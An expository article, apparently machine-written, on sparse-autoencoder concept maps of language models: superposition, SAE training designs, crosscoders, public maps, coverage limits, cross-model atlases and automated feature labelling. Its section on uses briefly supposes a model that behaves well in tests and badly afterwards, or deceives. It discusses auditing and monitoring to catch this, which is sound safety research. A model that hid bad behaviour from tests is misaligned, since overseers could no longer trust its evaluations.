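# Using maps of a language model's internal concepts to test hypotheses about its structure and to explain its behaviour

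## What a concept map of a language model is and what it is proposed for

A concept map of a language model is a large collection of components that researchers have extracted from the model's internal activity, with a short description of each and a record of how they relate to one another. In the best-known example, the AI company Anthropic announced in May 2024 that it had extracted millions of components from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. It called the result "a rough conceptual map of its internal states halfway through its computation". Other groups have since mapped openly available models. They and Anthropic hope to use the maps to test claims about how a model organises its concepts, explain particular answers, and check models for dangers that ordinary testing misses.

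### From text to activations

Text reaches a language model as tokens: common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the list for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an adjustment and adds it on, so that (leaving out some rescaling) a layer turns the list h into h″ in two steps:

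h′ = h + attention(h and the lists at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is called an activation. After the last layer, a final step converts the activation at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. Because the layers only add to the residual stream, a list of numbers that an experimenter adds at one layer carries forward to every later one. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that this makes it possible to change a model's behaviour by editing its activations at an intermediate layer.

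In the five mid-sized open models compared in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026), an activation is a list of either 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. That is not large by the standards of computing, but a person can't tell what the numbers mean by looking at them. The architecture gives no reason to expect each position in the list to stand for one thing, with the 1,207th number, for example, rising whenever the text concerns bridges. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument for word embeddings, the lists that stand for single words, and puts the residual stream in the same class. If any reversible linear transformation is applied to the lists, and its reverse is built into the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before, although the numbers in the lists have changed.

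This fits Anthropic's finding that each concept is spread across many neurons (the individual numbers) and each neuron is involved in many concepts.

### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts as directions in this space, and that when several concepts are present their arrows add up. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

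h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)·w_d

where x is the input text, w₁ is the direction for the first concept (say, "is written in French"), and ρ₁(x) is how strongly that concept is present in x. The standard illustration comes from word embeddings: take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". How far the hypothesis holds is a matter for experiment. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a useful approximation in some settings and not as a universal law.

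A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model that can write about chemistry, London boroughs and Python presumably needs more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models get around this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Because they overlap, measuring how far an activation points along one concept's direction also picks up a little of every other active concept whose direction overlaps with it, which is called interference.

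For example, three concepts, A, B and C, could have arrows of length one in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). We read off a concept by multiplying the activation by that concept's arrow, number by number, adding the products, and replacing any negative result with zero.

| Concepts present | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
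|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C only | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, the reading is exact, even though three concepts share two numbers. When two are present, each is read at half its strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is identical to that of an empty text, so no decoding method can tell the two apart, as Shi and colleagues note. The scheme is therefore useful only when concepts are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most texts.

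Small networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the networks stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% they stored all five, as a pentagon. For three equally rare and equally important features, the best arrangement is the triangle in the example. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), common and important features tend to get the cleaner directions, while packing rare ones together does less harm.

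The table also shows why the raw numbers are misleading. The first number is −0.5 for B alone and for C alone, so it can't be matched to a single concept. However, mixed numbers do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give the counterexample of two concepts on perpendicular arrows that are rotated by 45 degrees. Both numbers then depend on both concepts, but the arrows still don't overlap, and rotating them back loses nothing. Superposition means that the directions overlap, so testing for it requires knowing the directions.

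Researchers find them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The entries are called features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from both hypotheses and trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the residual stream at Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer.

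### From a list of features to a map

A feature is a direction with a rule for when it is active. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, defines a concept as something identified by a description in ordinary language. To produce a list of labelled features, a person or, more often, another language model has to look at the texts on which each feature is active and propose a description.

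A labelled list of a million entries is too long for anyone to absorb. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, observe that people can inspect only a small fraction of a modern dictionary by hand, and that the usual shortcut, searching for a concept, finds only what the searcher already thought to look for. According to *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), a list also doesn't show which features belong to a subject such as biology and which only track punctuation or formatting, how the concepts within the subject cluster and connect, or which concepts support which others as the model processes a given text.

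A map adds relations between features to the list. The relation may be closeness (two features have similar directions), joint firing (they tend to be active on the same texts) or causal influence (switching one off changes the other). These measures may disagree, so it matters which one a map shows. Some maps show none of them. Marcílio-Jr and Eler arranged 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model, by running the features' labels through a separate text-embedding model and placing features with similar labels together. Features that are close on that map have similar descriptions, but they may not be close inside SmolLM2.

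A concept map of a language model differs from the concept maps that teachers and students draw, in which boxes hold ideas and arrows carry phrases such as "causes" or "is a kind of". The person drawing such a map chooses the ideas and decides how they are related. In a map of a language model, the training of the SAE determines the entries, the labels are guesses made afterwards, and a link is usually just a number. For example, Anthropic found features for Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo* near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. A person can easily see why each is there, but the map records only that the features are near each other, not that Alcatraz is a neighbouring island or that *Vertigo* is a film set in the same city.

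### What the maps are for

The proposal to use maps as evidence about a model's structure starts with neighbourhoods like that one, from which Anthropic concluded that the organisation of concepts in Claude corresponds, at least somewhat, to human notions of similarity. Later work has put forward much bolder hypotheses. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) borrow the methods of brain mapping. They group the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, into 270 "parcels", assign each parcel a function, and arrange the capabilities that the parcels support in four levels from perception to application. They offer this atlas as an answer to whether a model's internals form reproducible functional systems, and as a way to trace failures such as hallucination to particular parts of the model.

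A second proposal is to explain individual answers. Templeton and colleagues showed how this might work with an unfinished sentence about John, who has just said that he wants to be alone. The features for wanting to be alone and for sadness contributed most to the completion "sad", and both look like plausible steps towards the answer. *Unlocking AI understanding*, a sheet from Anthropic for business customers, raises the prospect of an "audit trail" for a specific output and mentions financial services as an industry that will need one. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), a visual explainer from Google researchers, also describes features as concepts that a model might use on the way to an answer. Its "global feature map" lays out 16,384 of them for readers to explore.

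Auditing is the use with the highest stakes. Ordinary safety testing examines what a model writes, but a model might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", a check on the inside of the model that would catch problems left behind by training and behavioural testing. Anthropic also suggested monitoring deployed systems for signs of deception, steering them towards better behaviour, and removing dangerous subject matter. In practice, an auditor has to train a new SAE for each new model and interpret its features from scratch. To reduce this work, Wu and Che propose building one atlas from several reference models, interpreting it once, and attaching each new model to it with a simple linear fit. Whatever the atlas fails to reconstruct in the new model goes into a separate dictionary, which their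 auditor searches for behaviour that the reference models lack.

Companies have not maintained all of these tools. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presented a browsable map of a much larger open model, with an interface for developers. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated both the interface and the demonstration.

The three uses need different qualities of evidence, so a map could be good enough for one and worthless for the others. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest level, some procedure reads the feature from the activation better than chance. At the highest, an account in terms of features correctly predicts the results of experiments that were not used to fit it. An alarm for text about biological weapons probably needs only a feature that can be read reliably. The claim that a model's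 concepts form a hierarchy also needs evidence that the directions are the model's own, because otherwise the hierarchy may come from the dictionary. An explanation of an answer needs evidence that changing the feature changes the answer by the route the explanation describes.

### What a user of a map has to answer

A concept map may not match what the model computes. Researchers read the concepts off a second network fitted to the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes this network as a proxy, which might reproduce the model's activations well but divide them in a way the model does not use.

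Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that the dictionaries of features used to make the map are orders of magnitude too small. They estimate that finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

An active feature may not mean what its label suggests. A feature labelled "deception" may be active because the text is about a liar. Templeton and colleagues warn against confusing a model's knowledge of lies, or even its ability to lie, with actual lying.

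These objections concern scale, interpretation and faithfulness, which come up at different stages of the work. Scale comes first, because a researcher has to train the dictionary and measure its coverage before labelling any features. Interpretation comes up when the researcher labels the features and chooses a relation by which to arrange them. To test faithfulness, the researcher switches features off or turns them up in the model and checks whether its output changes as the labels predict. A map that has been through these steps can serve as evidence about what shape the concept space has, whether there is one fixed set of basic features to find, and whether the organisation is modular and recurs across models. Explaining a single answer depends on the same checks, applied to one text at a time. A safety audit depends on all of them at once, often for a model that nobody has mapped before.

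## Building a map and measuring how much it covers

### Collecting activations

The first decision in building a map is where in the model to record activations. An SAE describes only the point in the model it was trained on, so mapping a second layer usually means training a second SAE. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream partly because it has fewer numbers per token than the inside of an MLP, so the SAE needs less compute. The residual stream should also contain the whole of a concept that the model builds up over several layers. They picked the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts in it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4 because they expected that layer to have many features without being specialised for predicting the next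 token.

The researcher then runs a large amount of text through the model and records the activation for each token. This can take a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, an activation of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes, although the token is only a few letters long. Recording a single layer over 40 billion tokens, the amount Gao and colleagues used for their largest SAE, would take up about 330 terabytes.

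The text used to build a map should ideally resemble what the map will describe, but features can carry over to other kinds of input. The text for the Claude maps included no images and no conversations in Claude's chat format. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was still active on pictures of the bridge, and turning it up changed Claude's answers in chats. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) mapped the chat versions of Google's open Gemma 3 models by taking SAEs they had already trained on ordinary text and training them a little further on conversations.

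### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is present in the activation x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction along which the SAE reads feature i, cᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. This is how we read off the three concepts in the triangle example, except that the SAE learns the reading directions and can use the constant to ignore weak interference. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

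x̂ = b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + f_F·d_F

F is the size of the dictionary, b is another learned constant, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i. Researchers often measure how close two features are by comparing their decoder directions.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss, averaged over the recorded activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. A dictionary with more features than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in many ways, and the second term, the sparsity penalty, favours those with small total feature strength. λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

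This loss doesn't measure whether a feature corresponds to a concept. Templeton and colleagues call it a proxy, and say it isn't clear how to trade error against sparsity or how to tell whether the trade was a good one. The proxy can go wrong in the triangle example, where a text with concepts A and B has the activation (0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding this activation from A and B takes two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A fourth dictionary entry in the direction of (0.5, 0.87) could rebuild it alone, for a penalty of λ. If A and B often occur together, the loss therefore favours learning "A and B" as a single feature, even if the model treats them as independent. Researchers have seen this in toy models, and McDougall and colleagues list it as an open problem for real ones.

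The penalty also distorts the strengths. Suppose only one feature is present, with true strength a and a decoder direction of length one. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, so in this simple case the SAE gives a feature of strength 10 a strength of 7.5, and gives any feature weaker than 2.5 a strength of zero. They believe this effect, known as shrinkage, significantly harms SAEs.

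### Limiting the number of active features directly

Later SAEs avoid shrinkage by limiting how many features are active, without penalising how strong they are. They do this in several ways. To see how these differ, suppose an SAE has four features, P, Q, R and S, and computes the following readings for two tokens.

| | Readings for P, Q, R, S | TopK keeps (k = 2) | BatchTopK keeps (k = 2) | JumpReLU keeps (thresholds 2, 2, 8, 2) |
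|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 9, 7, 6, 0.4 | 9, 7 | 9, 7, 6 | 9, 7 |
| Token 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 4 | 0.5, 4 | 4 | 4 |

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the k largest readings for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then only the reconstruction error. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly, which makes different SAEs easier to compare. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave a lower error than the original design at the same sparsity, and that the gap grew with dictionary size. TopK's weakness is that every token gets the same number of features. In the example, it discards a strong reading of 6 on the first token and keeps what is probably noise on the second.

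Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead. With n tokens in the batch, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest readings, regardless of which tokens they belong to. In their tests, it used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It used very few on the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. The finished SAE replaces the batch rule with a fixed threshold, because a token's features should not depend on which other tokens are in its batch. The threshold is estimated by averaging the smallest reading kept in each of many batches.

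JumpReLU gives every feature its own learned threshold. Readings above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. The loss includes a penalty on the number of active features. This number changes only in jumps, when a threshold crosses a reading, so ordinary gradients can't be used to learn the thresholds and training uses approximate gradients instead. Bussmann and colleagues object that reaching a chosen level of sparsity takes a lot of trial and error. McDougall and colleagues address this by penalising the squared distance between the number of active features and a target. They also penalise individual features for being active too often, which eliminated all features that were active on more than 10% of tokens.

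None of the three designs has proved clearly best. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK did better than both alternatives. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but when Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the model, JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions in all but the sparsest setting. They did not test whether people could interpret the features. McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better overall, and say they are now more excited about using SAEs on real problems than about research into new SAE designs.

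### Crosscoders

Training a separate SAE on each layer produces a separate dictionary for each, without showing which entries correspond across layers. A model may also spread one feature over several layers, in which case each SAE captures only part of it. Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. They consider it a fundamental problem and think that working on the residual stream only partly avoids it, because later layers may still add to a feature.

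A crosscoder is an SAE that rebuilds the activations of several layers at once. Each feature has a single strength, fᵢ, and a separate decoder direction for each layer ℓ:

x̂_ℓ = b_ℓ + f₁·d₁,ℓ + f₂·d₂,ℓ + … + f_F·d_F,ℓ

If the model represents "is written in French" in four layers, with the direction rotating a little from each layer to the next, a crosscoder can record it as one feature with four directions. A crosscoder can also be trained on activations from different models, which then share a dictionary. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 cover four layers of one model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. McDougall and colleagues restricted each feature to reading from one layer and contributing only to that layer and later ones, so that later activations can't be used to encode earlier ones.

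In a simple implementation, a crosscoder's parameter count and computation both grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the growth in computation to roughly linear by skipping inactive features, but they had to split the parameters across many chips. They also saved time by starting from single-layer SAEs that were already trained. Their first attempt joined the SAEs' dictionaries together, and the result contained many features from different layers that represented roughly the same concept. They therefore went through the layers in order and, each time they chose a feature, excluded its closest matches in later layers. Counting a model's concepts by adding up single-layer dictionaries leads to the same duplication.

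### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features, using the original design with ReLU and a penalty on strength. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active on each token, which for the largest SAE is less than one feature in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, which means the squared error was at most 35% of what it would be if the SAE always output the average activation.

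The 65% is a share of variance, not of Claude's concepts, and some of the missing variance may not consist of concepts at all. Gao and colleagues found that their measurements on GPT-4 fitted better if they assumed an error that no dictionary of this kind could remove, possibly because activations contain noise or other kinds of structure. Even 100% would not prove success. They point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, but nobody would learn anything from it.

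Many of the features were also dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as never being active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so the largest dictionary had only about 11 times as many live features as the smallest, despite being 32 times larger. A feature that is never active has no effect on the reconstruction, so training has no signal for improving it.

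Dead features turned out to be largely preventable. In tests without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die. They then set each feature's reading direction equal to its decoder direction at the start of training, and added a small term to the loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the other features missed. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million features of GPT-4, only 7% were dead.

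Larger dictionaries give lower losses. Both groups found that the loss falls roughly as a power law in the amount of computation, so each doubling of computation reduces the loss by about the same percentage (Gao and colleagues measured this for the reconstruction error alone). The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of tokens. When Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 until the error stopped improving, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. At that rate, a dictionary ten times as large needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much computation. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly with dictionary size for these models.

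### Public maps and their costs

Anthropic's dictionaries describe a proprietary model, so outside researchers depend on maps of open ones. Gemma Scope, which maps Google's Gemma 2, was the first big release to cover whole models. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing power to build it as to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

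Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out in December 2025 and covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a basic and a chat version. Every layer has SAEs at three points: the output of attention, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream. Most have about 16,000 or 256,000 features. At four layers of each model, there are residual-stream dictionaries and crosscoders with up to a million features. Building Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The ten Gemma models have about 89 billion parameters in total. At the time, Google DeepMind believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

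The Chinese company Alibaba has since released maps of its own open models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. It uses TopK with 50 or 100 active features, and almost all of its SAEs have a negligible number of dead features. Covering every layer takes a lot of compute, even for one of the smaller models. Activations in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 numbers, and each of the 65,536 features in a dictionary has a reading direction and a decoder direction of that length, so each SAE has about 540 million parameters. The SAEs for all 36 layers have about 19 billion, more than twice as many as the model itself. A month later, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, released SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. For the largest, which also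 has 8 billion parameters, they trained SAEs on only some of the layers. They still describe SAE training as computationally expensive and the supply of open SAEs as limited.

| Map | Models | Layers | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | the middle one | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues, largest | GPT-4 | one, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million |
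| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes | all | 16,000 and 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers |
| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen models | all | 32,000 to 128,000 |

The open releases have grown mainly by covering more layers and more models. Their individual dictionaries are much smaller than those Anthropic and OpenAI trained in 2024. Qwen-Scope contains about 37 million features across all its layers and settings, and many of them are probably duplicates. The largest Claude dictionary has nearly as many features for a single layer.

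A few SAEs exist for much larger open models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. The company added the recording step to software built to run models quickly, and collected 3 billion activations in one night. That is less than a tenth of what Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, but it suggests that collecting the data is manageable even for very large models.

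### The concepts that are missing

The scale objection is that even the largest of these dictionaries leave out much of what the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues looked for the corresponding features by giving Claude a short prompt for each concept and taking the five features most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether the description picked out the concept. In the 34-million-feature dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. This procedure could miss a feature that ranked below fifth or had a poor description, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. Such misses are unlikely to explain the whole gap, given how much Claude knew about the boroughs.

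To find out what determines whether a concept gets a feature, researchers took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. How often a concept appeared in the training text mattered a great deal. Elements that appeared often almost always had a feature, and those that appeared rarely did not. For each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a feature was about the same in all four categories, and slightly below one divided by the number of alive features.

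The largest dictionary has about 12 million alive features, so its threshold is about one in 12 million, or 83 mentions per billion tokens. A concept mentioned 500 times per billion tokens will probably have its own feature, and one mentioned ten times probably won't. The same calculation gives the thresholds for the other dictionaries, and how large a dictionary would need to be to pick up a concept mentioned once per billion tokens.

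| Total features | Dead | Alive | Approximate mentions per billion tokens for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 83 |
| not yet built | | 1 billion | 1 |

The last row requires 83 times as many alive features as the largest Claude dictionary had. The dictionary would need 2.9 billion entries in total if 65% of them died again, or about 1.1 billion if only 7% died, the rate Gao and colleagues achieved. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, even the smaller dictionary would have almost 9 trillion parameters for a single layer.

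Training would be a problem too. Templeton and colleagues suggest that an SAE may need a fixed number of examples of each concept, in which case the data must grow in proportion to the number of features learned. Training a dictionary 32 times as large on 83 times as much data would take about 2,700 times as much compute as their largest run. If the data needed grew only as the 0.65 power of the dictionary's size, it would take about 300 times as much. But Gao and colleagues note that such slow growth can't continue indefinitely, because there would eventually be almost no data per feature. These estimates leave out the model's other layers. Templeton and colleagues conclude that the field needs much more efficient algorithms. They suggest dividing the dictionary into parts so that only some of it runs on each token, or using gradients from the model to learn rare features from less data.

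The rule comes from one layer of one model and from single-word concepts, so applying it elsewhere is risky. If it roughly holds for the open maps, they miss many concepts. To be covered by a dictionary of 128,000 features, a concept would need to come up about once in the length of a novel. This is especially worrying for safety audits, because an unusual trigger for bad behaviour, or the details of making a particular weapon, may be very rare in ordinary text.

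An auditor may be able to get around this for a chosen subject. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to Claude's own training data, so they couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in Claude's data matters. If the SAE's data matters, an auditor concerned with chemistry could train an SAE on a lot of chemistry text and get a more detailed dictionary for that subject with a reasonable amount of compute. This wouldn't help with dangers the auditor hadn't thought of.

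Templeton and colleagues also argue that a concept without its own feature may still be in the reconstruction, because several broader features can specify it together. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. Twelve million features form about 72 trillion pairs, so even if almost all pairs are meaningless, a dictionary can express far more concepts than it has features. The missing boroughs could therefore be represented by combinations of features, though nobody showed that they were.

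This caveat seems right, but it helps some uses of a map more than others. Two features can reconstruct the activation for New York City as well as one can. But if the city has no feature of its own, someone searching the labels for it will find nothing, and someone who switches off "in New York state" to suppress it will also affect Buffalo. A map can therefore do well on one measure of coverage, the share of the activation its features can reconstruct, and badly on another, the share of concepts that have their own feature.

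Gao and colleagues tried to measure the second more systematically. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment or language of a text, and checked how well the best single feature did on each. Larger dictionaries generally did better. But the test covers only concepts somebody thought to include, and it assumes the model represents them the way people do. McDougall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers still didn't agree on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

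### Attaching a new model to an existing map

One reply to the objection that maps take too many resources to build is to attach each new model to an existing map, as Wu and Che also propose. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses a labelled Gemma Scope dictionary, called a Concept Atlas, of about 16,000 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It attaches eight other models to this map, including GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

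They run the same 500,000 sentences through both models. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, they keep only the highest value that each atlas feature, and each number in the new model's activations, reaches anywhere in a sentence. This gives two large tables, A_c for the atlas and A_s for the new model, with one row per sentence. They then look for the matrix T that makes

‖A_s − A_c·Tᵀ‖²

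as small as possible, subject to the condition T·Tᵀ = I. The condition allows T to rotate or reflect the space but not to stretch it, and the method is known as Orthogonal Procrustes. Each row of T describes one number in the new model as a mixture of atlas features. To find a concept, the user picks the atlas features whose labels match it, and T turns them into a direction in the new model. A query for chess, for example, led to a neuron in the chat version of Llama that is active on text about the chess program Houdini. Adding the direction for "dogs and cats" while Llama was telling a joke replaced its scarecrow with a cat that wanted to be a "purr-cussionist".

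In one of several tests, Puri and colleagues took 100 randomly chosen atlas features and checked whether the translated direction picked out the same sentences as the original feature. Average precision, which is high when the right sentences are at the top of the ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.046 for a random ranking. The match is therefore much better than chance but far from exact. Ordinary linear regression, which leaves out the condition on T, scored 0.13 to 0.23.

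In a second test, they took 454 neurons in Llama with reliable descriptions, ran texts matching each description through the atlas, and checked whether the resulting query identified the right neuron. It nearly always did, with a score of 0.97 out of 1. However, they had kept a neuron only if it responded to its own texts more strongly than any other neuron did, which makes the task easier. The random score they report, 0.015, is also what one would expect when ranking 454 candidates, so the test probably ranked only these neurons and not the whole layer.

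The steering results are more useful because Puri and colleagues compared translated directions with the obvious alternative, directions found in the new model itself from example texts. They scored each method by how much of the possible increase in on-topic outputs it achieved. Averaged over five layers of Llama, directions found in Llama scored about 38, translated ones about 32, and random ones between 2 and 3. In a separate test, steering all five layers at once with directions built from labelled atlas features scored 85. The scores measure only whether a text is on topic, so a repetitive or incoherent one can still count as a success.

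The method needs much less text than an SAE. The 500,000 sentences contain about 15 million tokens, whereas training and labelling an SAE typically takes billions. The method kept most of its quality with only 50,000 sentences. Puri and colleagues estimate that it makes interpreting a new model 10 to 100 times cheaper.

This is a good answer to the complaint that every new model needs an expensive new map, but it helps much less with the missing concepts. An atlas with 16,000 features from a small model has no entry for most of what a larger model knows, and translating the atlas can't add any. It therefore leaves out anything the new model has learned that the old one had not, which is what a safety auditor would most like to find. Wu and Che's separate dictionary is meant to catch such things, but it requires training an SAE for each new model again, if only for the new part.

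## Naming the concepts and arranging them

### Writing and scoring labels

Training an SAE gives each feature a direction but no name. Because there can be millions of features, researchers have a language model write the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues published an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model they were mapping and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then showed Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model, 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. One feature was active on words such as "return", "circle back" and "retreat", and Llama described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return. The researchers estimated that labelling a million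 features this way would cost $200.

The choice of passages affects the label. Many researchers use only the passages on which the feature is strongest. Paulo and colleagues found that this gives concise, specific labels that fit the strongest activations but miss many of the weaker ones. Sampling passages from the whole range of strengths gives labels that cover more activations, but some are too broad to mean much.

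The next step is to test the label on passages that were not used to write it. A second language model reads the label and predicts where the feature is active. In simulation, the oldest version of this test, the model predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In detection, it only decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Paulo and colleagues estimated that, at 2024 prices, checking 100,000 labels with Llama would cost $588 by detection and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation. All three scores agreed moderately well with human ratings, and fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

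SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, uses detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives its score as

score = passages judged correctly / passages judged

This one number mixes two properties that matter for different uses of a map. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. (In medical statistics "specificity" has a different meaning, and the property meant here is closer to what statisticians call precision.)

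### Specificity and sensitivity

Templeton and colleagues tested the specificity of four features of Claude 3 Sonnet: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, rated roughly 1,000 activations by how well the text fitted the label. The text always fitted well where the feature was strongly active, but less well where it was weakly active. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on mechanical instructions about which holes to run a part through.

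Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Claude may use activation strength to represent confidence, the features may respond weakly to related ideas, the SAE may separate features imperfectly, or the labels may be slightly wrong. They are not too concerned, because the strongest activations have the most effect on Claude's behaviour. This is more reassuring when a very active feature is used to explain an answer than when an alarm is triggered by any activation. They also chose these four features for their straightforward meanings, so the result doesn't extend to a typical feature in the map.

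Sensitivity is harder to measure, because it requires a fair sample of texts about the concept. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues confirmed that the bridge feature was the most active feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's Golden Gate Bridge article in each of several languages. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a way to test thousands of features without using labels. GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 passages on which a feature is active and writes ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it is active.

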